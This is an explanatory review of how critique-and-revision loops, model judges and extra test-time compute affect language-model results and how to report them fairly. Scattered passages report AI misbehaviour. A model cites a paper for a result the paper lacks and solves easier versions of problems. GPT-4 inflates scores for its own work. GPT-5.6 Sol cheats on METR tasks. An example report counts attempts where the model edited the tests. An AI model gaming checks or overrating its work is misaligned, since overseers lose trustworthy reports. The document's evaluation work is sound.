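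Even in mathematics, a critic can't find every fault by checking the argument alone. Aletheia cited a real paper for a result that the paper doesn't contain, which a critic can discover only by reading the paper. It also tended to interpret ambiguous questions in the way that was easiest to answer. Of its 63 technically correct answers to the Erdős questions, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't meant, often a trivial one. Checking the steps more strictly wouldn't have caught these, because the steps were valid. The critic would have needed a clearer statement of the intended problem.

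## Judging revisions of open-ended answers

Most essays, advice, legal arguments and translations can't be judged by anything as decisive as a counterexample to a proof. Recovery and harm rates don't apply well either, because a revision can improve one quality of a text and damage another. Whether critique seems to have helped therefore depends heavily on how the revision is graded.

### Checklists, preferences and grades

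A checklist is good at detecting omissions. RefineBench used checklists and found that unaided revision raised scores in law by several points. But a checklist gives no credit for good points that its writer didn't think of, and it usually doesn't penalise padding.

In a pairwise comparison, a grader reads two answers and picks the better one. The grader needs no checklist, but if they prefer the revision, their choice doesn't show why. Experts can instead grade qualities such as accuracy and style separately, which takes the most work but keeps a gain in one from hiding a loss in another.

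Models often grade answers in place of humans. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists three known biases of these judges: they can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 65 percent of the time, a revision loop that only made answers longer would win 65 percent of its comparisons. You can measure this bias by padding some drafts with empty sentences and having the judge compare them with the originals. Real revisions should win clearly more often than the padded drafts do.

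### Caveats that add nothing

Suppose someone has $8,000 in savings earning 4 percent and an $8,000 loan at 7 percent, and asks whether to use all the savings to repay the loan. Here are an invented draft and two possible revisions:

- **Draft.** "Yes. The loan costs you $560 a year and your savings earn $320, so repaying it leaves you $240 a year better off."
- **Revision with caveats.** "Repaying the loan is likely to be beneficial, as it could save you around $240 a year. However, every situation is different, many factors may be relevant, and you may wish to consult a financial adviser."
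- **Revision with new considerations.** "Repay most of it, but keep enough for a few months' bills, since borrowing again in an emergency could cost far more than 7 percent. Check for an early repayment fee too. A fee above $240 would wipe out the first year's saving."

With a short checklist, a judge might check whether the answer compares the interest, allows for emergencies and mentions fees. The draft and the revision with caveats each cover one of these points, and the last revision covers all three. But the revision with caveats is more than 50 percent longer than the draft and sounds more careful, so a judge asked which of the two is more nuanced could easily choose it, even though it is arguably worse because it leaves out the two figures behind the $240.

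A useful caveat identifies something that would change the advice, such as a fee above $240. A caveat like "Every situation is different" isn't useful because it would fit any answer. A judge can apply this test if the prompt asks it to name each consideration the revision adds and explain how it would change the advice.

### Telling good objections from bad ones

Critiquing an argument is only useful if the objections are sound. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, politics, philosophy of mind and other fields that have no answer key. They assume that experts can often agree on how good an objection is even when they disagree about the conclusion. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target,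 and whether its claims are correct. Another scale, "dead weight", measures how much of the text is irrelevant to criticising the position.

Separate grades for centrality and strength can be misleading. For one critique of approval voting, one rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same, 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend using only the product of these two grades.

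One of their examples is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, since that premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. It scored between 0.95 and 1.

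Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. This was one of its largest mistakes, but it shows how a loop can go wrong, because a model that trusted the critique would rewrite the wrong premise. More capable models generally agreed better with the experts, but extra reasoning didn't typically help. Even these scores may overstate how well the models judge critiques. Most of the long critiques that the researchers wrote are strong, and model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, so a judge could do well just by recognising length and style.

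### What revision did to literary translations

Translation is a good test of revision because a translation can read well and still be inaccurate. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models translate literary texts and revise their own translations for up to four rounds. The seven language pairs were English into Czech, German, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and Japanese into Chinese.

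The most reliable method was to translate about 2,000 words at once, then revise sentence by sentence with the full text in view. The models typically changed 25 to 40 percent of the tokens this way. When they revised the whole text at once, five of the nine models changed less than 5 percent, and their translations improved less.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not one of the nine, marked the errors. Each minor error takes off 1 point, each major error 3 and each critical error 5, and the score is 100 minus the points lost per 1,000 tokens. A 2,000-token passage with ten minor and four major errors loses 22 points, or 11 per 1,000 tokens, and scores 89. The table shows how DeepSeek-V3's scores changed after four rounds with different requests. The overall score is not an average of the other three.

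| Request | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the translation | +3.6 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| List the errors, then revise | +3.5 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Correct errors of accuracy | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Improve the text without seeing the original | −0.8 | −3.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 |

Writing a critique first did no better than asking directly for an improvement. DeepSeek's critiques listed 1,921 errors where Claude found 643, and only 9 percent of the errors DeepSeek listed matched any that Claude found, even by general category. Asking for accuracy improved accuracy but gave a smaller overall gain. Hiding the original answer kept most of the gain in fluency, which suggests that the model mostly didn't need the original to make its usual improvements.

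Professional translators then graded translations by four of the models, covering more than a million translated words, without knowing which system had produced each one. These are the changes they found after the plain request to improve the translation:

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
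| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

The translators confirmed that revision made the texts better overall and that accuracy gained least. Accuracy fell for three of the four models. For those three, the translators found the largest gains in style and terminology, whereas the automatic judge's scores had shown gains mostly in fluency. The translators also rated the critique step less highly than Claude did. The critique step improved DeepSeek's overall score by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.8 for the plain request.

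In a smaller test, translators compared DeepSeek's drafts with its fourth revisions in German and Spanish. For fluency, they preferred the revision in 76.5 percent of passages and the draft in 2.0 percent, with the rest tied. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50.0 percent and the draft in 15.7 percent, a more favourable result for the revisions than the error counts. Nearly all of that accuracy advantage came from Spanish, where translators preferred the revision in 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 14 of 27 in German. The Spanish revisions may have been more accurate, but smoother prose can also seem more accurate than it is, and marking errors one by one partly guards against that.

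### Fixing errors or rewriting in the reviser's style

Tan and colleagues argue that a model revises a draft by making it more like what the model would have written, rather than by finding and fixing faults as a human editor does. They think the existing draft limits how far the model goes.

The best evidence comes from having models revise each other's translations. DeepSeek's translations initially scored 85.7 points, and those of the much weaker Qwen2.5-14B scored 64.8. After DeepSeek revised both sets for three rounds, they scored 89.8 and 88.3, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 1.5. When Qwen revised DeepSeek's translations, their score fell by about 10 points. An editor who only corrected errors might miss many, but wouldn't normally make a good translation that much worse.

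Tan and colleagues also checked whether DeepSeek changed the words it had been least sure of when translating. Its uncertainty distinguished changed words from unchanged ones 50.3 percent of the time, no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against targeted repair, because a model can later correct a mistake it was confident about.

Their last test used the probabilities that DeepSeek assigned to a translation $y$, with and without the original text $x$:

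$$s(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y\mid x),\qquad s(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y)$$

After four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision, $s(y)$ rose by 0.057 and $s(y\mid x)$ fell by 0.175. The average token became about 6 percent more probable as ordinary prose and about 16 percent less probable as a translation of the original. The rise is consistent with the model moving the text towards its own style. The fall is harder to interpret because DeepSeek wrote its draft by greedy decoding, so almost any change would have made the draft less probable given the original.

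If Tan and colleagues are right, choosing a reviser is much like choosing a writer. A separate check against the source is also worthwhile, because the usual revision may smooth the sentences without fixing errors of meaning, making those errors harder to notice.

### When the critic also grades the result

In some loops, the same model writes the text, criticises it and decides whether the revision is better. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested such a loop with six models. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

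GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. Its first version described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 and a human grader both scored this −11 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. Two revisions later, the translation began with "Presently" but still made the same mistakes. The human grader again gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0.

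In a sample of such translations, GPT-4's scores for its own work rose steadily over ten rounds of revision, while the human grades did not measurably improve. GPT-4 overrated its work by 8.1 points at the start and by 14.6 after the tenth round. Fluency did improve according to an automatic measure.

Self-preference explains part of this. When Xu and colleagues had models rewrite another system's translations in their own words, quality fell but the models overrated the results more. The acceptance rule probably explains another part. A program that keeps only higher-scoring versions will accumulate overrated ones, just as best-of-N does, even if the judge doesn't favor its own text. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B choose among its own samples, it overrated its choice by 8.75 points with one sample and 20.9 with 32.

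Outside feedback helped GPT-4 correct its translation. A scoring model given a correct translation marked where the errors were without supplying the corrections, and GPT-4 translated the parts about the mice and their recovery correctly within two revisions.

Self-preference doesn't seem to affect every kind of revision. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models small corrections to their own drafts, such as adding a required word, after a program had confirmed that the corrections worked. The models rejected 15.3 percent of them, while other models rejected 20.4 percent of the same corrections. The study used only 85 drafts, so the difference could be due to chance, and the results can't rule out small effects. The study also didn't test changes to style or argument, where models would have more room to favor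 their own writing.

A model from another developer is therefore a safer judge of open-ended revisions. It should see the draft and the revision in random order, without the critique, so that it can't favor the revision merely for following the critique's advice.

### Where critique has improved open-ended work

Self-Refine measured its large gains in dialogue by preference, and human judges also preferred the revised answers, so revision can produce answers that people like better. The translation grades also support this. A reader of a translated novel may reasonably want the revised version for its style, even if it is no more accurate.

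Training the critic can add to these gains. Kim and colleagues trained a critic on whether its advice improved the draft and trained the writer on revisions that beat its first drafts, alternating between the two models. This raised the writer's score on WritingBench from 72.33 to 76.72, a larger gain than from training only the critic. Scores also rose on HelloBench, which covers other long-form writing, and DeepResearch-Gym, which covers research reports. Models grade those two benchmarks, so human grades would make the result more convincing.

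Naming the quality to improve is much easier than training a critic. In Javaji and colleagues' 12-turn loops, asking Claude Sonnet 4 for more practical research ideas led to near-perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Asking for more novel ideas raised originality early on, but feasibility fell over time. A request for "better" ideas doesn't specify which of these qualities to favor.

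Selection sometimes fails because none of the candidates is good. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports that generating and re-ranking research ideas produced no strong ideas that weren't duplicates, while refining the ideas did. But refining every idea produced more duplicates than refining a varied selection, and much of the effort went into ideas that were already alike.

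### Drafts that grow alike

If every revision moves a text towards the reviser's style, texts will tend to converge. Tan and colleagues saw this when they revised 16 DeepSeek translations of each document. The average score rose and the gap between the best and worst shrank, so in that case much of the lost variety was poor translations.

Convergence is more worrying when people's opinions differ. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku were given the same essays and comments. The researchers compared the revisions using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The students' small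 revisions went in many directions, while the models' larger ones moved the essays in a common direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal changes.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that perhaps America wasn't ready for them. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which means the opposite. It also removed the "perhaps", so the revised essay stated its conclusion with more certainty but gave a reason that no longer supported it.

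Repeated revision can also make answers longer while adding little new content. By the twelfth turn of Javaji and colleagues' test, when the prompt asked for novelty, Llama 3.1 8B's ideas had grown to more than 16 times their original length, but fewer than 9 percent of its short phrases were new to the conversation. Claude's ideas grew about fourfold, and 84 percent of its phrases were new. Groups of models can also lose correct answers. In *TUMIX* (2025), agents that read one another's answers gradually settled on a shared one, and the chance that at least one agent was right fell steadily over the rounds.

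The measure of variety needs checking too, because a count of distinct ideas can depend as much on the method of counting as on the loop. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took hypotheses about biological mechanisms and replaced the event that starts each one, which by their definition makes it a different mechanism. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 83 percent of the altered hypotheses as different, while comparing embeddings detected 8 percent and comparing words detected none. Changing Claude's instructions moved its figure from 38 to 96 percent.

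Byun and colleagues also found that critique can make results less repeatable. When they started several runs from the same hypotheses without critique, the runs always ended with the same mechanisms. With one round of critique, 58 to 76 percent of the matched hypotheses differed between runs. The first round changed the hypotheses by 34.5 percentage points more than rerunning the system did, and going from one round to five added only 1.3 points. These figures suggest that a critic makes most of its changes in the first round, but they don't measure improvement, because nobody yet knows which hypotheses are correct.

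### Confidence and hedging

Critique can also change how sure an answer sounds. Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024). The philosophers found the models of the time too neutral to help them think, and some called them "bland" or "cowardly". Abdulhai and colleagues found similar neutrality in essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among people who had none. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people without strong opinions may have used it more.

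Questions with known answers make it easier to test whether a change in confidence is justified. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, asked models to state their confidence, criticise their reasoning and state their confidence again, for up to five rounds. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Self-critique widened this gap on factual questions (from 0.195 to 0.238 for Qwen2.5-7B on one set) and narrowed it slightly in mathematics. Qwen generally became more confident over the rounds, while a Llama model became less confident, so the change seems to have depended more on the model's tendencies than on the evidence. Training a model on another model's critiques of its confidence worked better than self-critique on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

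A more specific request can help. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate whether a programming task had succeeded. Asking them to look for bugs before estimating reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. Claude also got better at telling successes from failures. GPT did not, so its improvement seems to have come mainly from giving lower estimates overall. This brings its average estimate closer to the actual success rate but doesn't help a user decide which program to trust.

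Forecasts are a good way to test hedging because their outcomes eventually become known. Suppose a model gives each event in a set a 90 percent chance, then lowers this to 70 percent after a critique. The table shows the expected Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

| How often the events happen | Score at 90 percent | Score at 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
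| 90 percent of the time | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 70 percent of the time | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The same hedge worsens the forecasts by 0.04 if the model was well calibrated and improves them by 0.04 if it was overconfident. A reader can't tell which has happened from the more cautious wording alone. Before adding a critique step to forecasts or advice, it is therefore worth having the model state probabilities before and after critique on past questions whose answers it can't already know.

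## Comparing procedures at equal cost and reporting what a model can do

A critique loop or a tree search usually takes several times as much computation as a single-shot answer. When it scores higher, the gain may come from the critique or search itself, or just from generating more tokens. One way to find out is to give a simpler method, such as longer reasoning or a vote over more sampled answers, the same amount of computation. This requires counting all the computation each method uses.

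### Counting everything a procedure uses

Suppose a model has to answer 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each, and a normal attempt takes 1,000 tokens including the reasoning. The provider charges $1 per million tokens that the model reads and $5 per million that it writes, and the model writes 100 tokens a second. These four procedures each write 8,000 tokens per question:

- **One long attempt** reasons for 8,000 tokens.
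- **Eight votes** come from eight normal attempts that run at the same time.
- **Four rounds of critique** follow a normal attempt. Each critique takes 750 tokens and each revision 1,000, and every prompt includes all the earlier drafts and critiques.
- **A small tree** builds a solution in four steps of 250 tokens. At each level the model writes four possible steps and spends 250 tokens scoring each one, and the program keeps the best two.

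| Procedure | Calls per question | Tokens read per question | Cost of 1,000 questions | Wait per question | Votes the same money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long attempt | 1 | 200 | $40.20 | 80 seconds | 7 |
| Eight votes | 8 | 1,600 | $41.60 | 10 seconds | 8 |
| Four rounds of critique | 9 | 33,800 | $73.80 | 80 seconds | 14 |
| Small tree | 32 | 22,400 | $62.40 | 20 seconds | 12 |

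The critique loop costs 77 percent more than the eight votes because the model keeps rereading a growing history. At equal cost, it has to beat 14 votes. Showing the model only its latest answer and critique would cut the cost to $52.80, about the price of ten votes. Many providers also charge less for text they have already processed, which would narrow the gap. But someone waiting for a reply might care more that the loop takes eight times as long as the vote.

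Procedures with the same token limit can use very different numbers of tokens, so the limit is a poor substitute for the number used. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two procedures up to four times the token allowance of a single attempt. On programming tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used about six times as many tokens as a single attempt when it wrote three programs and chose one, but only 1.3 times as many when it criticised and revised its program. The ratio could exceed four because a single attempt rarely used its full allowance.

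### Equal tokens, unequal information

Two procedures can use the same number of tokens and still give the model different information. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same token budget for each of several procedures on 15 hard programming tasks. Sampling many programs and using the tests to pick one levelled off at 86.7 percent, while a loop that fed test results back to the model reached 100 percent.

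This is good evidence that test results help, but the difference is two tasks. The error reports also included the expected output for the tests, which the model never saw when it was only sampling. Putting the tests in the first prompt would show how much of the gain came from the loop itself. The final score also came from these tests, not from a hidden set.

A grader also needs input that shows the faults. A vision model rated 14 of 15 figures perfect from screenshots, but a program that measured the layout found defects in 12 of the 15. The screenshots had cropped out some of the faults, so the model could not have detected those.

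The stopping rule must not use the answer key either, since that accounted for many of the early gains from self-correction.

### What equal budgets showed in 2024

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, tested seven strategies, some simple and some elaborate, with models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They typically allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. A plain majority vote over chains of thought usually matched or beat the elaborate strategies at the same budget. Much of the elaborate strategies' published advantage had therefore come from extra computation.

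Debate among six agents over three rounds took only 18 calls, but its token count rose quickly because each agent read the others' answers. The answers also became less varied with each round. Reflexion, in which a model reflects on a failed attempt before trying again, did worse than both voting and debate. It beat voting by a wide margin only when an oracle told it whether its answer was right. GPT-4 was a poor replacement for the oracle. On grade-school mathematics, it accepted 99.2 percent of right answers but caught only 15.6 percent of wrong ones.

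Tree of Thoughts was an exception. With GPT-4, it clearly beat voting on the Game of 24 even at equal budgets, though with GPT-3.5 it did worse than voting. Most of its cost came from scoring. It solved 72 of 100 puzzles for $33.53 when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 scored them. Using GPT-4 for both raised the total to 76 puzzles and the cost to $159.87, or about $32 for each extra puzzle.

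Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a fixed amount of test-time compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had trained to revise its answers, and a verifier trained to score individual steps. They sorted 500 competition problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them.

On easy problems, spending the whole budget on successive revisions worked best, probably because the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, which gave the model a chance to find another approach. Tree search helped on the third and fourth difficulty levels. On the two easiest, it made answers worse as the budget grew, apparently because it exploited the verifier's mistakes. Nothing helped much on the hardest level.

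Snell and colleagues found that choosing the method by each problem's difficulty did about as well as best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the samples, for instance 64 instead of 256. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per problem and left these out of the count. The approach saves computation only if difficulty can be estimated from far fewer samples, for example by checking whether the first few answers agree.

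*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) finds that the best way to allocate compute also depends on the model and the scorer. With a suitable allocation, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of competition problems. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no strategy was always best.

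### Newer models, and the option of buying a better one

Yang and colleagues tested five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks and counted every call, including critiques and judgments, toward the cost of the procedure that made it. The table shows the average change from a single attempt, in percentage points. Only two of the models had a large enough context window for the revision procedure.

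| Task | Two attempts and a simple rule | Three attempts and a model's choice | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Workflows in simulated apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command-line tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

On programming tasks, the simple rule kept the program that passed more of the public examples. In mathematics, the rule was a vote, which is of little use with only two answers. In the last two kinds of task, actions have lasting effects, so the model compared several plans and carried out one, or reviewed its own progress every two steps.

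The 8.6-point loss on programming came mostly from a fault in the set-up. When the judging model failed to name a choice, the system submitted nothing. Yang and colleagues reused the saved programs and submitted the first usable one in such cases, which turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Using the public examples to choose a program raised the gain to 6.8 points and took less compute, since it needed no judge. Reporting only the original result would have wrongly suggested that the extra attempts caused the loss, when the system mainly lacked a fallback.

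Similar failures make the workflow results hard to interpret. MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage of the procedure in 159 of 160 workflows, so its score provides almost no evidence about whether comparing plans helps. The evidence against the regular self-reviews is better, because they reduced the number of workflows DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed from 78 to 55.

Extra computation should also be compared with using a stronger model. In mathematics, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of 60 problems in single attempts, at $0.103 per problem. Flash solved 52 with three attempts and a judge, at $0.176 per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is roughly half the price, Flash would have been slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 tasks in single attempts at about a cent each, so a more elaborate procedure could have solved at most one more.

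### One long session or several

Coding agents can work on a problem for many hours, revising and testing as they go. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared this with starting again. They ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly, where every submission gets a numerical score and no best solution is known.

They measured progress with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict how often one player will beat another. Suppose you make $n$ independent attempts and a rival of equal ability makes $m$. The best of all the attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so it is yours with probability $n/(n+m)$. Your odds of winning are $n$ to $m$, and on the Elo scale that is a lead of

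$$400\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

points. Ten times as many fresh attempts are therefore worth 400 points, whatever the problem. An agent that gains more than this from a tenfold longer session is benefiting from its earlier work. If it gains less, fresh attempts would be a better use of the tokens.

Several agents started above the 400-point rate, but across all problems combined, all four had fallen below it by the time they approached 100 million tokens. The best human contestants on similar problems kept gaining faster as contests of 10 to 14 days went on, so the agents' problems still had room for improvement.

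For the agent Kimi Code on one packing problem, the change came at 38 million tokens. With a total of 100 million tokens, three parallel sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to winning about 82 and 89 percent of comparisons. The best number of sessions varies by problem, though, and Liu and colleagues found this one by first measuring the agent's progress on the same problem. Like Snell's difficulty estimates, that measurement takes additional compute.

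Parallel sessions worked well there because a program scored every submission. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on searches, programming and other tasks without such a scorer. Making four attempts instead of one increased the chance of getting at least one right by about half, but none of the methods for choosing an attempt achieved the full gain. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the attempts than the agents that had made them, so a judge from another developer isn't always an improvement. Longer sessions often helped at first and then stopped helping or lowered the score.

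### How many runs it takes

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. A lead of two or three points based on one run of each system may therefore be luck.

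A standard formula gives the number of runs needed. If a system's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, and you want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5 percent significance level, each system needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With $\sigma=1.5$, that is 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1. These match the figures that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites from an analysis of the same benchmark. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

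In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration was ahead of another by 0.054 in a single run, and by 0.300 on one task. More careful measurement later put the difference at 0.0035, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, which includes zero.

Repeated runs don't make up for having few questions. If a system solves 80 percent of 100 questions in one run, the standard error is 4 points, and most of that may come from which questions happened to be in the set. Running the same 100 questions 20 times gives a precise score for those questions, but the system may still score differently on others. When two procedures answer the same questions, it helps to compare them question by question, because both were given the same easy and hard ones.

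### When a score is too low

The UK's AISI finds that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do. Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so the same limit can underestimate them more than it does older models and make progress look slower than it is.

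Higher token limits are often affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

METR (2026) describes two ways to report results when the score depends on spending. An evaluator can raise the budget until the score levels off and report that score, though some scores may never level off. Or the evaluator can fix a target score and report the smallest amount that reaches it, which works only if the model can reach the target. Suppose one system scores 60 percent for $1 per task and doesn't improve with more spending, while another needs $5 per task to reach 60 percent but reaches 80 percent for $50. The second system is more capable, but the first costs less for anyone who needs only 60 percent.

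METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon isn't how long the model can work alone. Because it is calculated from success rates, it also depends on the budget.

Scoring rules can matter even more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

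### When a score is too high

Pass@N can overstate what a user would get. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attempt each task in Terminal-Bench 2 five times. Single attempts succeeded 83.1 percent of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1 percent of tasks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one of the five attempts, the success rate was 86.5 percent, so a user would get about 38 percent of the possible gain over a single attempt. Pooling attempts from every system on the public leaderboard raised the share of tasks with at least one success to 98.9 percent.

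For some purposes, pass@N is still the right number. An attacker who tries to break into a computer can see whether an attempt worked and may need only one success, so a test of dangerous capabilities should allow for many attempts. Someone who relies on an agent every day may care more about how often all of its attempts at a task succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues report both figures for DeepSWE-preview, a programming model. It solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five.

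The surrounding software can also change a comparison between models. When Li and colleagues gave each agent only the tools for the task at hand, GPT-5 averaged 60.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.4 percent. When the agents had to pick from one large collection of tools, the scores fell to 47.1 and 45.0, and GPT-5's lead shrank from 12.5 points to 2.1. A missing library can also lower a score. Claude Opus 5.5's programs initially solved 93 of Yang and colleagues' 100 programming tasks, and the same programs solved 99 once the test machine had numpy, a common package for numerical work.

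### What a report needs to state

Yang and colleagues recommend publishing the single-attempt score, the resources actually used, how often a right candidate was available, and what happened at each stage of selection or revision. A reader also needs to know the model version, effort level, tools, limits and grading rules. All of this can fit in a paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> We ran version 3 of the model at medium effort on 200 programming tasks, with a command line but no internet access. Over five runs, single attempts solved 61 percent (95 percent interval 55 to 67) at an average of $0.80 and four minutes per task. Using the public tests to choose among five attempts solved 68 percent (62 to 74) for $4.10. One attempt at maximum effort solved 66 percent (60 to 72) for $3.90. At least one of the five attempts was right on 79 percent of tasks. We used hidden tests for all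 scoring. Three percent of attempts reached the token limit, and we counted these as failures, along with two attempts in which the model edited the tests.

The share of attempts that reached the limit shows whether a larger budget might have raised the score. The 79 percent figure shows how much a better method of choosing could add. The maximum-effort result matters most to a buyer, because running at maximum effort costs about the same as choosing among five attempts and solves only four fewer of the 200 tasks. That difference is too small to justify building the more complicated system.
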